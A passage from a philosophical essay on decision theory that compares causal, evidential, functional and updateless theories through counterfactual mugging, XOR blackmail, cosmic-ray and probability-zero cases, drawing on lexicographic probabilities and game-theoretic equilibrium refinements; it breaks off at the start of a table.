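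We can compare the cases fairly by removing the gratitude. Suppose a driverless car scans the agent, rescues her only if it expects her to burn $1,000 on arrival, and then drives off. Burning the money now looks much more like leaving money in a box. Similarly, if the predictor in the leg case wanted people to burn $1,000 instead of cutting off a leg, the advice would seem pointless to a critic but hardly monstrous. How strongly people react seems to depend on how vivid and large the loss is and on whether anyone benefits from it. Probability seems to matter much less, since Bentham's Bulldog finds FDT's advice crazy both when it harms one follower in a trillion trillion and when it harms 999 in a thousand.

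There isn't much evidence about what people think of the less gruesome cases. Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes agreed, after some back and forth, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. Few of them were using EDT's reasoning. Some may have agreed just to stay consistent in front of their teacher, but the report suggests that some beginners find it acceptable to violate MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle when a policy of one-boxing has got them a million dollars.

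The last column of the table suggests a possible compromise. An agent could stick to a policy that now harms her whenever she is better off for having had it, and drop it otherwise. She would then pay the driver, leave the $1,000 and cut off the leg, but she wouldn't take the box with the bomb, since that policy has not benefited her. UDT doesn't allow this compromise, as the next case shows.

### Counterfactual mugging

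Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a completely honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. She learns this only after the toss, so she could not commit herself beforehand, and she will never meet the predictor again. Nesov also specifies that the coin is deterministic, so even if physics has many branching worlds, practically none of them contains a version of her who gets the $10,000.

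By the prior, the policies are worth:

- pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refuse: $0

Unlike the hitchhiker, she gets nothing for her money. Her loss isn't due to a rare error either, because half of the people with the better policy end up in her position. The predictor asks for money half the time, whether or not the person would pay. Her willingness to pay only affects what she would have received on heads.

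According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under CDT and EDT but pay under UDT. The UDT result depends on her not conditioning on the toss. If she takes tails as given, the policy of paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

A commenter under Nesov's post tries to make paying seem natural with an example. A prize company comes to your house selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw for $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again and may want him to do the same another time. It also isn't clear that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. If he wouldn't have, your willingness to repay gains you nothing when the ticket wins, and the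 analogy with Nesov's case fails.

Other retellings have a similar problem. According to LessWrong's summary of the case, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if predictors regularly made such offers. But then paying once can improve what the agent gets later, so even a causal decision theorist might do it. Willingness to pay in that setting is therefore little evidence about whether to pay when the offer is made only once.

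A card game in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a better illustration, because it needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *q* that the card is high, and Alice loses *q*² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob can work out that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and averages a loss of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents a game.

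If Alice hides a low card instead of showing it, she pays 25 cents for the sake of a high card that she knows she isn't holding. Demski and Garrabrant say this is the same problem as counterfactual mugging. Bob only has to understand how Alice thinks, and people do something similar when they keep quiet about harmless facts so that their silence on other occasions gives nothing away. They usually expect further occasions, though, and a causal decision theorist who will play only once would show the low card.

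### Whose worlds have no probability?

FDT's defenders complain that Bomb tests their theory in a world with almost no probability. Yet in counterfactual mugging, they recommend giving up $100 for the sake of a world to which the agent assigns zero probability. A critic can therefore turn the complaint against them, since the improbable bomb really is in the box, but nobody will ever receive the $10,000.

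| | Probability by the prior | Probability for the person choosing |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bomb, for someone who would take Left | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 |
| The coin landed heads | 0.5 | 0 |

The defender replies that when the policy was assessed, heads had a probability of one half and the bomb had almost none. She uses the first column in both cases and the critic uses the second in both, so both are consistent. Neither gives weight to a world that has no probability by their own standard. So "your world has probability zero" isn't a neutral objection for either side, because it depends on when one measures the probability.

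Soares and Fallenstein argue for the first column on the grounds that an agent who chooses policies can always respond to her observations exactly as an updating agent would, while the updating agent can't always imitate her. They say that whenever the two agents behave differently, the one who chooses policies does better. This is correct if outcomes are weighted by the prior, but the woman who has just seen tails still loses $100 by paying.

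In one variant, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay leave with $9,900 for certain, while people who always refuse leave with nothing. So an agent who gives weight to the side of the coin that didn't come up ends up richer in the real world. Once she has seen the coin, refusing would still save her $100 whatever she would have done on the other side, so a causal decision theorist will call her irrational, as he does one-boxers. But he can't object that she lost money for the sake of a world that doesn't exist.

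The reply has a weakness in Nesov's original case, where the agent had never heard of the offer and nobody assessed the policy beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant say that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, so the prior has to describe what she would have thought if she had considered everything.

The prior also includes offers the agent didn't get. Another commenter under Nesov's post imagines a rival being who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose the agent opens a magic box, and the rival comes out with probability *r* and Nesov's predictor with probability 1 − *r*. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *r*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *r* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *r* is below about 0.33. If she starts with *r* = 0.4, she should refuse under UDT even when Nesov's predictor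 comes out and she can see that the rival isn't there. This is the right result for UDT if the rival really might have come out. The $4,950 sum therefore settles the original case only if the prior contains nothing but the coin.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The defender's reply relies on the other outcome having once been possible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a LessWrong post, removes this feature by replacing the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. The agent must choose how she will respond to the offer before she is able to calculate the digit, but she can calculate it by the time she receives the offer.

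One answer counts as heads and the other as tails, with Nesov's payoffs. At the start she gives each a probability of one half, so the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. She then calculates the digit and finds that it is on the losing side, and the predictor asks her for $100. Her calculation proves that the winning answer was always false. According to the post, this looks to her like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

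Nesov's coin was deterministic, so in one sense it could not have landed heads either, but a world with a slightly different past in which it did is consistent. No consistent world has a different millionth digit of pi, so she gave weight to the winning answer only because she was ignorant of the arithmetic.

This makes the reply depend on how ignorant she was. A commenter on the post notes that an agent faced with a very easy fact would have worked it out before settling on a policy, and would never have chosen to pay. Suppose two agents follow UDT, but one calculates faster. The quick one knew the digit from the start, so by her prior the policy of paying was worth −$100. For the slow one it was worth $4,950. Both now face the predictor with the same proof, yet under UDT the quick one should refuse and the slow one should pay. The same could happen with a coin if one of them had an early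 tip about the toss. But the coin case has a natural starting point, the moment before anyone could know how it would land, and arithmetic has no equivalent.

It is also unclear what the predictor is forecasting. If the coin lands heads, the predictor can ask what the agent would do on seeing tails. If the digit is on the winning side, the predictor has to ask what she would do after verifying that it is on the losing side, which a careful agent could never verify. One commenter concludes that the problem is defined only if she doesn't check, in which case the predictor can lie to her. Someone else suggests that the predictor assume the false answer and count her as someone who pays if the proof of "she pays" is much shorter than the proof of "she refuses". But then her reward could depend on how easy the digit is to calculate, and another commenter asks why she should suffer for that.

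Some participants would still pay. One argues that ignorance is the same whatever it is about. If an ordinary fact is locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a sum, not knowing the fact feels exactly like not knowing the answer. The two may feel the same beforehand, but that gives her no reason to keep acting as if she were ignorant once she knows the answer. Another participant would pay even when the fact looks as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, as long as he can verify that the predictor made an honest attempt to pick the question at random. This rescues the defender's reply, since the predictor might have picked a question on which he would have won, but only because the random choice of question replaces the coin. If the predictor would have used this digit whatever happened, there was no other outcome in which the policy could have paid off.

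The most interesting response comes from a participant who accepts UDT's answer for ordinary coins. He says UDT works with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and observations only tell the agent which of them she is in. He thinks learning a mathematical fact instead changes what she believes is in the collection. He doesn't know how to weigh her old view of the collection against her new one, but tentatively concludes that she shouldn't pay in this puzzle.

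A defender could adopt a rule of ignoring observations, but not proofs, when assessing a policy. Her reply to the critic would then still work for the coin, but she would have to admit that some worlds lose all their weight once the agent learns they are impossible. She can't apply the rule everywhere, because FDT itself relies on supposing mathematically impossible outputs. She would still have to explain why those impossibilities should count when a different digit of pi shouldn't.

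## Can a theory's own advice make a case impossible?

An agent's decisions affect which stories could be true of her, though they can't change a digit of pi. Suppose an infallible predictor blackmails only people who would pay. A story in which the predictor blackmails someone who would refuse contradicts itself, while the same story about someone who would pay is consistent. Soares builds an argument on this in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the exchange with the anonymous correspondent. If the description of a bad situation can be true only of people who follow a certain theory, followers of other theories will never be in that situation, and he counts this in favour of the other theories.

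### A cosmic ray

In Soares's simplest example, which has no predictor, an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of hitting her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would normally do. If she learns that this has happened, she must have a $1,000 hospital check-up. She knows that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her.

A follower of EDT considers what each act would tell her:

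- take $100: a ray has hit her, so she ends up with $100 − $1,000 = −$900
- take $1: no ray has hit her, so she ends up with $1

She therefore takes the $1, except on the rare occasions when a ray makes her take the $100. The description is true of her because she believes it.

A follower of CDT doesn't think her choice affects cosmic rays. If *r* is the chance that one has hit her, the $100 is worth $100 − *r* × $1,000 and the $1 is worth $1 − *r* × $1,000, so the $100 is $99 better whatever *r* is. She takes the $100 if no ray hits her and the $1 if one does, which is the reverse of the description. FDT gives the same advice, because the ray doesn't depend on her decision procedure either.

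Soares concludes that one can control a follower of EDT by telling her facts about herself, whereas a follower of CDT or FDT would make the supposed fact false. An EDT follower can be led to either choice this way. Suppose she knows instead that she takes the *$1* if and only if a ray has hit her. Under EDT, the $1 is now worth −$999 and the $100 is worth $100, so she takes the $100, and this description comes true as well.

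Soares and Fallenstein used an earlier version of the example against a repair to EDT. The repair is meant to avoid EDT's trouble with acts of probability zero by leaving the agent slightly unsure what she will do. In the example, this uncertainty comes from the cosmic ray, so she takes the $100 only in worlds where something has gone wrong in her brain. Under EDT, the act's value depends entirely on those worlds, so possibilities with almost no probability determine what she does even when no cosmic ray hits her.

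A defender of EDT can fairly ask how the agent came to know this about herself. If she has watched herself leave $100 behind many times, she must have had some other reason for doing it the first time. The example is therefore less worrying in practice, though EDT still gives her no way to escape the belief once she has it.

In this example the causal decision theorist gains by rejecting a stipulation, and hardly anyone would accuse her of fighting the hypothetical. The stipulation is about her own choice, and someone who is still deciding can't treat that as given. A case can imply such a stipulation without stating it. If the predictor in MacAskill's Bomb case were infallible, the bomb in Left would imply that the person takes Right, so the description would already settle the choice she is supposed to make. MacAskill avoids this by letting the predictor err, and even a tiny error rate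 is enough.

### What choosing makes impossible

Soares thinks the cosmic-ray example illustrates a general point, that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". If a program compares several acts and outputs the one with the best result, it would be contradictory for that program to output a worse one. Similarly, someone who writes a program to fill in tax returns arranges the machine so that the current can consistently flow only in the way that fills them in. On this view, people build a decision theory into a machine to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely, so it is a virtue if some descriptions of bad situations cannot be true of the machine.

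But every theory makes some descriptions impossible, and the situations it excludes are not always bad. Suppose the predictor with the transparent boxes is infallible. A follower of CDT would take both boxes if she saw the million, so she can never see it, though she would want to. Making a description impossible is therefore not a merit in itself. We still have to judge which outcomes a theory excludes and how much they matter.

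### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail is a harder case. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true.) In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the homeowner would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

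- the house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay
- the house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay

In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the usual name because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

There are four combinations to consider, since the letter may or may not arrive and the house may or may not have termites. If the predictor is infallible, only two of them are possible for any given homeowner:

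| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

So a homeowner's policy settles which two combinations are consistent, but it has no effect on the termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, the expected losses are:

- pay: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000
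- refuse: *t* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better by (1 − *t*) × $1,000. With *t* = 0.1, a policy of paying costs $100,900 on average and a policy of refusing costs $100,000. Levinstein and Soares also charge the payer $1,000 when she has termites, even though she receives no letter in that case. This raises the difference to $1,000, and refusing is still better.

A follower of EDT who receives the letter reasons differently. If she pays, the letter can be true only if she has no termites, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it can be true only if she has termites, so she loses $1,000,000. She therefore chooses to pay. As Yudkowsky points out, the predictor can then check the houses of EDT's followers in town and write to everyone who has no termites and can afford to pay. People who refuse get the letter only when they do have termites, so for them it is a valuable free warning.

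Soares and Fallenstein's original version involves much larger sums. A trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million on the same terms. On average, a policy of paying costs 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein designed the case so that Eells's appeal to self-knowledge would not help. The researcher's message depends on whether the program pays, so paying remains informative even if the program knows it is inclined to pay.

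EDT itself recommends refusing if the agent can choose her policy before any letter comes, because at that point people who would pay are just as likely to have termites as people who would not. Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying.

### Does perfect prediction contradict itself?

The correspondent in the MIRI exchange suspects a contradiction here, as with the Damascus problem, and would rather begin with stated probabilities. Suppose someone who follows CDT or FDT never pays, and has just received the letter. She must have termites. But if she paid now, she would have to be in the world without termites, since otherwise the infallible predictor would have been wrong. So it seems that she can change whether she has termites, and that paying is the best strategy once the letter has come, even though refusing was the best one at the start.

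Soares answers that the problem survives if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, and perhaps even 51 per cent if termites cost enough compared with the letter's demand. We can check this with *t* = 0.1, assuming that the predictor always knows whether there are termites and is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse:

| Predictor's accuracy | Expected loss given the letter and paying | Expected loss given the letter and refusing | Average loss with a policy of paying | Average loss with a policy of refusing |
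|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $2,121 | $916,667 | $100,892 | $100,000 |
| 51% | $97,457 | $103,659 | $100,508 | $100,000 |

EDT recommends paying in every row, though refusing is always the better policy. When accuracy is below 100 per cent, all four combinations of letter and termites can occur whatever the homeowner would do, so there is no contradiction. This answers the objection, but it also makes Soares's own talk of contradictions less important. Refusing still costs less even when it no longer makes anything impossible, because whether the house has termites doesn't depend on whether the homeowner would refuse.

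Soares also gives an answer that applies even when the predictor is infallible. The predictor has to decide whether to send the letter before she knows which situations will occur, so she imagines the homeowner holding the letter when the house is sound and works out what the homeowner would do. If the homeowner would refuse, the letter would be false, so the honest predictor doesn't send it. This situation never happens because of how the homeowner would respond to it. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this to reasoning about a move in a game that rational players would never reach.

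This explains well how a refusal can protect people who never have to make it, but not yet why the homeowner should refuse when she is holding a real letter.

### Should the letter go, or the termites?

Take a homeowner who would refuse and who has received the letter from an infallible predictor. Her house has termites. When she supposes that she pays, she can't keep the letter, the termites and the correct forecast together, and each theory gives up a different one:

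| | What she keeps | What she gives up | Her loss if she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | letter, correct forecast | termites | $1,000 |
| CDT | letter, termites | correct forecast | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | termites, correct forecast | letter | $1,000,000 |

She refuses and loses $1,000,000. By FDT's calculation, paying would have left her no worse off in the world she is in, so its reason for refusing comes from the world where the house is sound. In that world, someone who would pay receives a letter and loses $1,000.

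Only CDT's supposition breaks the stipulation about the predictor. EDT's supposition is consistent with the story, since a homeowner could pay, have the letter and have no termites. So EDT would pass a consistency test and CDT would fail it, even though CDT gives the right advice. The objection to EDT is that paying does not get rid of termites. Soares relies on this too when he tells the correspondent that paying is just burning $1,000. It is a claim about what depends on what, and we can't derive it from the list of consistent worlds.

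Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition here. A person could suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays, which might have been true, instead of supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. This would suit the comparison of policies, because payers and refusers are both possible. But a refuser who supposes that she is a payer must still decide whether to remove the letter or the termites from the supposed situation, so Schwarz's suggestion makes the supposition less strange without settling what else would be true under it.

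### An impossible situation and an impossible input

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a post on LessWrong, raises another problem, about what the infallible predictor is forecasting in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver has to forecast what a person would do in the city, but an infallible driver never takes someone there who wouldn't pay. Asking what such a person would do in the city therefore assumes a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that she pays and that she doesn't.

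One way out is to pretend that the driver sometimes makes mistakes. For example, he might draw a number from 1 to 10,000, pick up everyone if he draws 1, and forecast perfectly otherwise. Even if he draws 120, we can imagine that he had drawn 1, so it makes sense to ask what a person who never pays would have done in the city. The post objects that people may reasonably treat an infallible driver differently from one who errs very rarely. A forecast of how someone would treat the fallible driver could then be wrong about how they would treat the infallible one.

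The post's own solution is to ask about inputs instead of situations. The hitchhiker's input is the sequence of her observations: the terms of the problem, then the desert, then the city. People who pay can observe this sequence, so it is well defined. The driver can run the decision procedure of someone who never pays on this input and get "don't pay", even though no consistent story leads such a person to the city. It is therefore meaningful to ask how she would respond to an impossible input, although the post regards it as meaningless to ask what she would do in an impossible situation. UDT works similarly, as the post acknowledges, since its policies include acts for observations that the agent could never consistently make.

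The distinction also limits what Soares's argument can establish. The homeowner has only a letter, which a neighbour who wants $1,000 could have forged, so she has no guarantee that the whole story is true. If she would refuse to pay and knows that her house is sound, she can conclude that no honest and infallible predictor wrote to her. But she is still holding a letter, and her policy must assign an act to that situation. Even ignoring the letter amounts to refusing. The fact that the story can't happen to people like her is a good reason to doubt it, but it doesn't settle whether she should pay.

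For the homeowner this hardly matters, because paying doesn't help with termites no matter who wrote the letter. It hardly matters in the cosmic-ray example either, because the agent gains $99 by falsifying the description. Both examples make it look easy and harmless to refuse to fit a bad description, because the act that falsifies the description also has the better effects. In real blackmail that act can have worse effects, since refusing leaves the victim much worse off if the threat is genuine.

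### When the virus arrives anyway

Soares and Fallenstein's other researcher releases his virus only on programs that would pay the $100 million, so for a program that would refuse, the virus is an unreached situation if he never errs. But suppose that the program gives one chance in 1,000 to the possibility that he releases the virus on everyone, whatever he expects them to do. If the crash costs $150 million, the expected costs are:

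- refuse: 0.001 × $150 million = $150,000
- pay: $100 million

When the virus arrives, a program that would refuse to pay can infer that it has met the indiscriminate researcher, since the careful one would not have sent the virus. Its disposition to refuse did not influence him, and paying would save it $50 million. Under UDT it should still refuse, because it receives the same input from both researchers, and a program that would pay on this input loses $100 million to the careful one.

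The description is now consistent, and the program is in the case it describes, so a defender of UDT can't reply that the program's advice makes the case impossible. She can still say that the case is rare and that the policy's expected loss was small under the prior, as Demski does about the bomb. So if an error is possible, however unlikely, she has to replace the argument from inconsistency with the rarity defence, which relies on the same disputed standard.

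In a footnote to the exchange, Soares gives a different argument for refusal. He describes a variant in which the program may rewrite itself after the researcher has copied its code but before the researcher decides about the virus. As with a pill offered after the forecast, the change has no benefit according to CDT, and could only increase a loss of $100 million to $150 million. So a program that follows CDT doesn't rewrite itself, the researcher foresees this, and the program pays. Soares finds this outcome unacceptable. He concedes, though, that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument could persuade a true follower of it to decide otherwise in a problem that has already begun. He is addressing people who haven't settled on a theory, and he asks them to judge that paying is a bad result, much as MacAskill asks them to judge that burning is.

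## How do probability theory and game theory treat situations of probability zero?

If a machine plants the bomb at random with probability 10⁻²⁴, a follower of UDT who finds it pays the $100, since the same tiny number multiplies both possible losses. This reasoning fails when the number is zero. Suppose someone throws an infinitely fine dart at a line one metre long, and the machine plants the bomb only if the dart lands exactly on the 25-centimetre mark. The dart has to land somewhere and could land there, but any single point has probability zero. With D again as the cost of burning, her response to the bomb adds this to the expected cost of her policy:

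- take Left: 0 × D = $0
- take Right: 0 × $100 = $0

Suppose two policies differ only at one observation, which has probability zero whatever the agent does, and her response to it affects nothing else. The policies then have the same expected utility under the prior. A rule that ranks policies only by this expected utility therefore permits her to burn to death to save $100. Defenders can't excuse this as a drawback of a policy that is good overall, as they do in MacAskill's story, because here being willing to take Left doesn't benefit her in any other situation.

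### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

The obvious remedy is to take the bomb as given and work out her expected utility afresh. But the usual definition of conditional probability,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

has no value when P(B) is zero. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, point out that under standard expected utility theory, an agent is indifferent between all acts given an event she did not expect to occur. So people who score a theory after the facts are known have a problem too. MacAskill can answer that someone looking at a live bomb needs no formula to know what Left would do to her. That works when the observation settles everything that matters. Often it leaves something open, and then she needs new probabilities that she can't calculate from the old ones.

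Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio is the wrong definition, because many of the probabilities it leaves undefined have obvious values. If the dart landed at either 25 or 75 centimetres, the chance that it landed at 25 is surely one half. If a point chosen at random on the Earth's surface lies on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is also one half, although the equator has no area. The problem also arises in finite cases. An agent who learns that a die landed odd gives "even" probability zero, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, must still be 1.

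Some philosophers reply that a rational agent never gives probability zero to anything possible. Hájek answers that this view makes it always irrational to update on evidence in the standard way, since doing so gives probability zero to the possibilities the evidence rules out. He adds that the view would also make an omniscient God irrational.

We could also treat zero as the limit of small positive chances. For the equator, we would take thinner and thinner strips around it and see what the ratio approaches. But strips that are wider in the west than in the east can also shrink to the equator, and Hájek notes that they can give an answer above one half.

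The same thing happens in the Bomb case if the predictor is infallible and the person is certain that she would take Left. If *r* is again her initial probability of being someone who would take Right, and both *r* and ε are small, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about *r* / (*r* + ε) that she will take Right after seeing the bomb. If both are zero, this is 0/0. The limit depends on how quickly each of them shrinks:

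| How *r* compares with ε as both shrink | Probability that she will take Right approaches |
|---|---|
| *r* = √ε | 1 |
| *r* = ε | 1/2 |
| *r* = ε² | 0 |

When she sees the bomb, she has to give up her certainty about either the predictor or herself, and the two zero probabilities give her no reason to give up one rather than the other.

### Two repairs

Hájek proposes to take conditional probability as basic and to define ordinary probability in terms of it. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, credits Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti with the first formal versions of this idea and sets out the rules. Anything has probability 1 given itself, the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add up, and

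P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U)

whenever V is part of X and X is part of U. If P(X | U) is above zero, we can divide by it and recover the usual ratio. If it is zero, the equation holds whatever P(V | X) is, so the agent has to supply that number herself.

Philosophers still argue about this repair. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* describes an open dispute over whether the ratio defines conditional probability or merely agrees with it in most cases. Pruss (2025), in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*, wants a theory on which a dart is more likely to hit the exact centre of a target than 0 is to equal 1, though the classical theory assigns both probability zero. As the title says, Pruss thinks basic conditional probabilities can't generate such comparisons.

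In the dart and bomb cases, this repair helps only people who evaluate choices after learning the facts. They can now say what to expect given the bomb, but people who evaluate choices using the prior still multiply the value of whatever happens in that case by zero.

Blume and colleagues instead give the agent a ranked series of probability distributions, called lexicographic probabilities. She compares two acts by their expected utility under the top distribution and uses the next distribution only if the acts tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. In their example, a die can land on a face or, with infinitely smaller probability, on an edge. Bet *x* pays *v* dollars if the die lands with the face numbered 1 up. Bet *y* pays $1 if the face numbered 2 comes up or the die lands on any edge.

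- top level: *x* is worth *v*/6 dollars and *y* is worth 1/6 of a dollar
- next level: *x* is worth nothing and *y* is worth $1

If *v* is $1, the bets tie at the top level and she chooses *y* because of the edges. If *v* is $1.01, she chooses *x*, and she would still choose it if *y* paid a trillion dollars for an edge.

With lexicographic beliefs, a follower of UDT gets the right answer about the dart. The policies tie at the top level, where there is no bomb. At the next level there is one, and paying $100 is better than burning. MacAskill's story with an infallible predictor comes out differently:

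| Response to a bomb | Cost at the top level (forecast right) | Cost at the next level (forecast wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $0 | D |
| Right | $100 | $0 |

Left is better at the top level, so she never consults the next level, however bad burning is. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, by contrast, a D above about $10²⁶ would have changed her choice. A defender of UDT can therefore fix how the theory handles the dart case without conceding anything about the predictor.

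A critic can use the same beliefs. To work out what an agent should expect given an event, Blume and colleagues drop every distribution that gives the event probability zero and condition the others in the usual way. If someone who would take Left sees a bomb, only the distribution on which the forecast was wrong remains, and in that case she can save her life by taking Right.

Blume and colleagues also prove that if a strategy is best overall, it is best given each piece of information the agent might receive. Their framework takes the possible states of the world as given, so what the agent would do has no effect on what she learns. In MacAskill's story it does have an effect, so the proof doesn't rule out good policies that require bad acts there.

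### Responses that matter in situations that never occur

The policies tied in the dart case partly because the person's response to the bomb affected nothing else. A different predictor might never plant bombs, but give $1,000 to anyone she expects would take Left on seeing one. The bomb then has probability zero whatever the person would do. But if the forecast is accurate, a policy of taking Left is worth $1,000 more than a policy of taking Right, because the predictor pays for it in the situation that does occur. Similarly, the homeowner who would refuse to pay if she received the termite letter benefits when her house is sound, because her policy keeps the letter from coming.

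Game theorists study the same effect in ordinary business rivalry. Suppose that Ann owns the only supermarket in town and Bob is deciding whether to open another. If he does, Ann can share the market with him or start a price war. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob stays out | 5 | 0 |
| Bob enters, Ann shares | 2 | 2 |
| Bob enters, Ann fights | −1 | −1 |

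If Bob is convinced that Ann would fight, he stays out and she earns $5 million. If he thinks she would share, he enters and she earns $2 million. Her threat is worth $3 million to her, although she never carries it out.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, Bob enters and Ann shares. In the other, Bob stays out and Ann would fight if he entered. Her plan to fight can be part of an equilibrium because of the same kind of tie as in the dart case. As long as Bob stays out, entry has probability zero, so planning to fight and planning to share both earn her $5 million.

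Belief in each other's rationality doesn't rule out the threat either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, rational players with a common belief that everyone is rational choose strategies that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do. Sharing does better than fighting if Bob enters but equally well if he stays out, so this test doesn't remove Ann's plan to fight.

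Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of a game that starts at some later point and can be treated as a game of its own. Subgame perfection requires the players' plans to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Once Bob has entered, Ann earns $2 million by sharing and loses $1 million by fighting, so her plan to fight fails this requirement. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which Bob enters and Ann shares. We can also find it by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the moves before it. Selten (1975) explains in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that the original concept was meant to exclude "disequilibrium behavior" in "unreached subgames".

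Game theorists can already reject a plan because of what it prescribes at a point with probability zero, so Ann can't defend her threat by saying that Bob never enters.

The test holds Bob's choice fixed while Ann's plan varies, however. Suppose instead that Bob forecasts her plan with error rate ε and enters only if he expects her to share. Her plans are then worth, in millions:

- fight: (1 − ε) × 5 − ε × 1 = 5 − 6ε
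- share: (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 5 = 2 + 3ε

Planning to fight is better whenever ε is below one third. Even a follower of CDT would want to have this plan before Bob makes his forecast. But followers of CDT and UDT disagree about what Ann should do if Bob forecasts wrongly and enters.

### Small mistakes

Subgame perfection fails to rule out some dubious plans. Suppose Bob can open a small shop or a large one, and Ann learns that he has opened a shop but not which size. Her decision doesn't begin a subgame, because she doesn't know which shop he opened, so the requirement doesn't apply to that decision separately. Selten's 1975 paper therefore introduces a stricter test based on small mistakes, or "trembles". Each player has a tiny chance of making any available move by accident, and an equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in such games as the chance of mistakes approaches zero.

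In the game with one kind of shop, let δ be the chance that Bob enters although he meant to stay out:

- fight: (1 − δ) × 5 − δ × 1
- share: (1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 2

Sharing is better by 3δ for every δ above zero, so Ann's threat fails again. A possibility with almost no weight breaks a tie, as it does with lexicographic beliefs. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume and colleagues, 1991) uses lexicographic beliefs to characterise Selten's perfect equilibrium.

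If Bob also forecasts Ann's plan, her two plans do not tie. His accidental entries lower the value of planning to fight from $5 million to $(5 − 6δ) million, while planning to share is still worth only about $2 million. Selten's test counts against the threat because it assumes that Bob's intended move stays the same when Ann changes her plan. A causal decision theorist would assume this if Bob had already made his forecast, but a follower of FDT would reject the assumption if Bob forecasts by modelling how Ann reasons.

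The result can also depend on which mistakes are more likely. In the game with two kinds of shop, say that Ann earns $2 million by sharing with either, while a price war earns her $3 million against a small shop and loses her $1 million against a large one. If *q* is the chance that the shop is small, fighting has an expected value of $(4*q* − 1) million, which is more than the $2 million from sharing when *q* is above 3/4. Suppose Bob opens a small shop by accident with chance δ and a large one with chance δ². As δ shrinks, *q* approaches 1 and Ann should fight. If we swap the two chances, she should share. As with the strips around the equator, treating zero as a limit gives a definite answer only if we specify how to approach it.

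Game theorists also disagree about whose mistakes to consider. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss a rival to Selten's concept in which each player allows for tiny mistakes by others but none of her own. They find it odd that a player in a world where mistakes are possible would risk making one later when she could secure her favourite outcome at once.

In Bomb, this choice determines whether a policy of taking Left can kill the person. If the predictor can err, the policy has an expected cost of ε × D. Suppose instead that the predictor is infallible and foresees even accidents, but the person's hand slips with probability δ when she reaches for a box. She then finds a bomb only if her hand is about to slip and take Right, so her policy of taking Left has an expected cost of δ × $100 and never kills her.

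### What should Bob believe about Ann?

Backward induction raises a further question about unreached situations, which is what to think of a player who has just made a move that rationality excludes. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns in a short game:

| Move | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
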